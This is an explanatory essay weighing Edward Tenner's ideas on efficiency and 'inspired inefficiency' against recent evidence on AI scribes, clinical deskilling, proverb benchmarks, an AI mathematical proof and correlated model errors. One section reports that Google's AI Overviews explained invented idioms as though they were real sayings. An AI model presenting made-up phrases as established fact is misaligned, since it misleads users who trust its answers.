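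AI may be able to reduce this desk work. An AI scribe listens to the doctor and patient and drafts a note for the doctor to check. In a trial by Lukac and colleagues (2025), 238 doctors used one of two scribes or worked as usual. Time spent writing notes fell by 9.5% more with one scribe, Nabla, than among doctors without one. With the other, Microsoft's DAX, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so wider use might save more time. Even so, the saving is far too small to offset two hours of desk work for each hour with patients. If the saving grows, Tenner's example will look less like a paradox and more like a software problem that took a few decades to fix. Tenner allowed for this possibility when he told Knowledge at Wharton that "it may just be that we are not doing it right".

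The evidence on doctors' skill is more worrying. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The doctors were experienced, but they had apparently become less watchful within a few months.

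Contractor and Reyes describe this pattern as consistent with deskilling, and the study does not support a much stronger conclusion. It was not a randomised trial, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier. The researchers also could not observe how the same doctors would have performed if the clinics had never introduced AI. Three months is too short to show whether the doctors would have adjusted.

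AI might also build medical skill. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, a review of four small studies of simulated surgery, found that trainees did slightly better with an AI tutor than with an expert, although the reviewers had little confidence in the result.

### When a lost skill matters

Tenner tends to treat lost skill, lost time and worse results as one kind of failure, but one can happen without the others. Suppose AI caused the entire fall in doctors' adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies done without it, from 28.4% to 22.4%. Suppose also that the same doctors find adenomas in 34.4% of patients when the AI is on (an invented figure). Their detection rate is then six points lower than it used to be without the AI and six points higher with it, so they find more adenomas overall if the AI is on for more than half of all examinations. If it is on for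 fewer than half, they find fewer, and their patients would have been better off if the clinics had never bought it.

The same calculation works for navigation, where a driver who cannot read a map is no worse off until the app fails, but not for schools, where pupils are there to learn the skill. If a Turkish pupil scores 42 in practice and 27 in the exam, the practice score doesn't make up for the exam score, because nobody needed the answers to the practice problems.

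## What is inspired inefficiency, and do language models undercut it?

Inspired inefficiency is Tenner's remedy for the paradox. On his website, he describes it as "the right amount of intuition and creative error". In his TED talk, he says that data and measurement are essential but not enough. He wants people to keep certain habits that look wasteful, not to slow down in general, because he thinks algorithms work better for people with those habits.

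The book's last chapter offers seven strategies. A review for Ramapo College lists them all, mostly in the reviewer's own words. The closest to a general rule is to aim for the middle of a ten-point scale that runs from human learning to algorithms. The slide rule is a good example of this mixture. Tenner told Knowledge at Wharton that his first boss in publishing, Herb Bailey, kept using one because it let him picture a range of scenarios. A slide rule does the multiplication, but the user has to place the decimal point, which requires a rough idea of the answer.

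Tenner also recommends physical presence, because people build trust and intuition by meeting face to face. In Inside CVC's *Edward Tenner on Unintended Consequences, Deep Organizations, and Boardroom Risk*, a podcast for corporate investors, he applied this to choosing company directors. He said it is hard to tell from people's writing whether they have good judgment, so you have to spend time with them. Trained intuition is judgment built through practice. The Kirkus Reviews notice of the book gives the example of a local driver's sense of which roads will be jammed at which hours.

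Other strategies leave room for accidents. Creative waste means spending time and money on ideas that may fail, as Haloid did with a copier that kept catching fire. Analog serendipity means browsing without a purpose, for instance along the shelves of an old library where some books have never been digitised. "Cognitive bootstrapping" means following several trails before settling on one line of search. Tenner also suggests paying search engines more for slow, deep searches that turn up more unexpected results. On desirable difficulty, UnHerd relays the advice to read a paper book in an archaic font when trying to grasp big ideas.

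All this advice assumes that people supply something machines lack and that they lose it if they stop practising. The evidence from classrooms and clinics is mostly about the second claim. On the first, Tenner's Smithsonian colleague Arthur Molella wrote in a blurb on Privacy Security Academy's *Efficiency Paradox* page that no electronic machine can match people's capacity for holistic thinking, serendipity and intuition. The Kirkus reviewer was more careful and called the human mind far richer than any algorithm "for the time being, at least".

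### Would people follow the advice?

Beckerman found Tenner's recommendations "sensible, if hard to imagine actually coming to pass". Jacobs thought the book's conclusion too obvious and pointed out in the Washington Examiner that much of its advice resembles Sherry Turkle's in *Reclaiming Conversation* and David Sax's in *The Revenge of Analog*. Jacobs still considered the book a useful collection of responses to Silicon Valley's habits of thought. Bantz called inspired inefficiency a "useful concept".

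Advice can be obvious and still go unheeded. Beckerman's own review describes Google executives who follow something like it by sending their children to the Waldorf School of the Peninsula, where pupils learn to knit, write with chalk and study fractions by cutting up quesadillas, all without screens. But the school is private, and most parents don't have that choice.

Tenner thinks the balance between algorithms and other ways of doing things "really depends on people's own behavior". He told Knowledge at Wharton that policy cannot decide it, and that many companies will gladly take over as much of a person's life as that person wants to delegate. This is reasonable for a driver deciding whether to look at a map, but much less convincing for a doctor, who cannot choose to keep paper records when the hospital requires electronic ones. Tenner also proposes, according to Beckerman, teaching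 high school students systematically how to search online, which a school system would have to adopt as policy.

Tenner himself describes another problem with individual choice. In a passage that Kirkus quotes, he says consumers don't learn the benefits of waiting and sellers have no incentive to teach them. If so, most people will keep choosing the quick option even when a slower one would serve them better.

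### The proverb test

Tenner's main example of what machines lack is tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot put into words. He told Knowledge at Wharton that it is "impossible to build into artificial intelligence systems". He said a small child can tell you what "a stitch in time saves nine" means, because people naturally think in metaphors. Someone from another culture could probably work it out too. This would be much harder for an algorithm unless it had a database containing the saying's meaning.

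Language models now do well on many traditional proverbs. In *BRoverbs* (2025), every commercial model tested on Portuguese proverbs averaged above 95%. *MasalBench* (2026) reports strong results for Persian proverbs in context, and the wrong meanings that models chose were usually plausible. Performance is uneven, though. In *WISDOM* (2026), which covers several languages and regions, the best open model scored only 0.31 when people graded its explanations, far behind the best commercial models.

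Even the high scores are weak evidence against Tenner, because the training text may have explained the traditional proverbs and so served as the database he had in mind. The *BRoverbs* researchers suspected that models were recognising memorable phrases among the answer choices. In *Proverbs Run in Pairs* (2025), giving models an explanation of a proverb did not noticeably improve their translations, perhaps because they had already learned its meaning.

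A made-up proverb is a better test, since nobody has written down its meaning. In April 2025, people noticed that Google's AI Overviews, the automatic answers above its search results, would explain almost any invented phrase if they typed "meaning" after it. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* reported the best-known example, "You can't lick a badger twice". Google's explanation was that you can't trick the same person twice. The programmer Simon Willison made up "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" and got the explanation that someone harmless or well-intentioned cannot stop a large, destructive event. *Hallucinated proverbs* (Zwicky, 2025) quotes *Wired*'s example, "a loose dog won't surf", which AI Overviews explained as a playful way of saying that something is unlikely.

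Journalists rightly treated these answers as failures, because the AI presented the phrases as established sayings. But the interpretations are sensible, and close to what a person might guess. The AI made the jump that Tenner considered so difficult. Its mistake was not recognising that the phrases were new. These are a few amusing examples that people chose to share, so they don't show how often the interpretations make sense.

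There is also evidence that models understand metaphors less well than such examples suggest. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could tell if one sentence followed from another when the pair contained metaphors. Results varied greatly with superficial features, such as sentence length and the number of shared words. They should not have depended so much on these features if the models had fully understood the metaphors.

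Tenner's reasoning is weakest where he concludes that, because people cannot state this knowledge, nobody can build it into a machine. That would follow if programmers had to write out every rule, but language models pick up patterns from vast amounts of text. The proverb was a particularly poor example, because people's writing contains so many examples of metaphor. It contains far less evidence of a nurse's sense that a patient looks wrong, and tests with proverbs don't show whether a machine could acquire that sense.

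### New ideas in mathematics and in books

Tenner also told Knowledge at Wharton that much of human progress has come from people breaking out of established patterns and intuitively finding more interesting ways of thinking. His example was *Moby-Dick*, which seemed like "this really weird book that broke all the rules" and did not sell well at first. He thought an algorithm might have defeated it entirely.

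In mathematics, AI has now made such jumps. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, which most computer scientists take to mean that no fast algorithm can do it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. This makes it hard to maintain that only people can break with the patterns they learned from.

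OpenAI's results also involved a good deal of what Tenner would call creative waste. It posted 722 manuscripts that day, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). The model had been given about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (*New Math from OpenAI*, October 2026), so roughly nine in ten produced nothing that OpenAI posted. The photocopier took two decades to get from patent to product, whereas a model can try thousands of problems with little human effort.

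Failed attempts do little harm in mathematics, partly because people can check which attempts succeeded. A mathematician or a proof-checking program can verify a correct proof, however strange it is. A publisher with a strange manuscript has no such check and must guess whether readers will like it. Asking a language model about *Moby-Dick* today would not test how well it judges unusual manuscripts, because its training text contains a lot of praise for the book.

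Human experts are not very good at this kind of guess. In unSILOed's *Episode 114*, a podcast from about 2021, Tenner said that an AI assessing books would probably have turned down *Moby-Dick*, but that 20 publishers had turned down Harry Potter. He told Knowledge at Wharton that an editor finally bought it after the editor's eight-year-old daughter wrote an ecstatic review. Tenner concluded that sometimes "you have to put something out there and see if it works". That remains good advice even if AI gets better at writing, especially since the song experiments suggest that success depends partly on luck, which no judge can predict.

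*A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity* (2025) tested 24 people and 24 language models on forming new words and interpreting or creating metaphors. The models scored higher on every criterion and in most of the tasks. But the researchers noticed that people more often bent the rules of the language, while models produced a wide variety of words and phrases within them. The researchers also scored the answers automatically, and a high score may not mean that readers would enjoy the result. Melville's kind of originality was closer to rule-bending, so the study gives Tenner a little support on literature even though the models scored higher.

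### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Tenner suggested avoiding some of the problems of AI by borrowing a practice from aviation. Aircraft designers use several computer systems for anything crucial, with different hardware and software by different programmers, because independent systems are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. The equivalent for language models would be to put a question to two or three of them and compare the answers.

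Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how independent language models are of one another. They compared how 71 models from one leaderboard answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Among 349 models from another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, pairs that both erred agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

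Models from the same company or with the same basic design tended to make more similar mistakes. Users could easily deal with this by choosing models from different companies. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. This is a more serious problem for Tenner's suggestion, because people would naturally pick the most accurate models as backups.

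Comparing models is still useful because it exposes every error that only one of them makes. But a person may be a better check, even one who makes more mistakes. Suppose a model gets 5 questions out of 100 wrong, and a second model gets the same five wrong, with the same wrong answer on three of them. Comparing their answers exposes two of the first model's errors. Now suppose a person gets 20 of the 100 wrong, but these are scattered at random, and only one is among the model's five. Comparing the person's answers with the model's exposes at least four of the model's errors. Somebody also has to check the 19 questions that the model got right and the person got wrong.

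These invented numbers illustrate what a useful inefficiency might look like. The extra checking would make sense for an aircraft but would waste time in a pub quiz. The person also has to answer before seeing the model's answer, and must have kept enough skill to do so independently.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, where Tenner had worried about monoculture. In one simulation, each of 20 employers used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked people at random, the expected share would have been 0.75 to the 20th power, or about 0.3%. Some of the difference may be justified, because some applicants are a worse fit. If all 20 employers had correctly identified the same best quarter, 75% of applicants would have had no interviews. Still, an applicant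 whom one model underrates is likely to do badly with the others too, so buying software from different companies only partly solves the problem.

Tenner told Knowledge at Wharton that redundancy leaves out serendipity and surprise. Kim and colleagues cite research that supports him on this point. Wenger and Kenett found that on creative tasks, different models' responses were much more alike than different people's.

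### Tenner since ChatGPT

Tenner seems to have said very little in public about generative AI since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. His latest book, *Why the Hindenburg Had a Smoking Lounge* (2025), is a collection of essays on unintended consequences. In *Essays from Edward Tenner* (2025), Harvard Magazine introduces an extract by saying that society seems "uncritically infatuated" with AI, but the extract itself is about risk. Tenner considers the argument that seat belts and antilock brakes are futile because they encourage people to drive more dangerously, and says safety statistics suggest that this is wrong as a general long-term rule.

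In an interview recorded after the Lisbon tram crash of September 2025, a host of Inside CVC asked Tenner what today's equivalent of the Hindenburg might be in AI, robotics or climate technology. Tenner replied by explaining why the airship had a smoking lounge. Half the passengers smoked, so the company could not make money without one, and a control on the air pressure was supposed to keep any fire from spreading. Passengers accepted the danger because smoking was so normal and the Zeppelin company had never lost a passenger. Tenner calls this a "community of expectations", in which a company, its employees and its customers share assumptions about risk, but he did not say how it applies to AI.

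Tenner's general advice was to launch new technology carefully, watch it closely and be ready to retreat quickly if a danger appears. He rejected the extreme form of caution, doing nothing that might have bad consequences, as "a formula for stagnation". Retreat is harder once people have lost the skills they would need to go back, since a hospital can switch off its AI much faster than it can retrain its doctors.

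Tenner's answer to this was that organisations should keep more expertise than they currently need. His example was the oceanographers at the Scripps Institution in California. Most of their work had no immediate use for the Navy, but he said the US government supported them because there would be no time to train new PhDs in an emergency. This is inspired inefficiency on a much larger scale than browsing in a library, and a stronger proposal because it doesn't require thousands of people to resist convenience individually. It is also a matter of policy, which Tenner had earlier said could not decide the balance.
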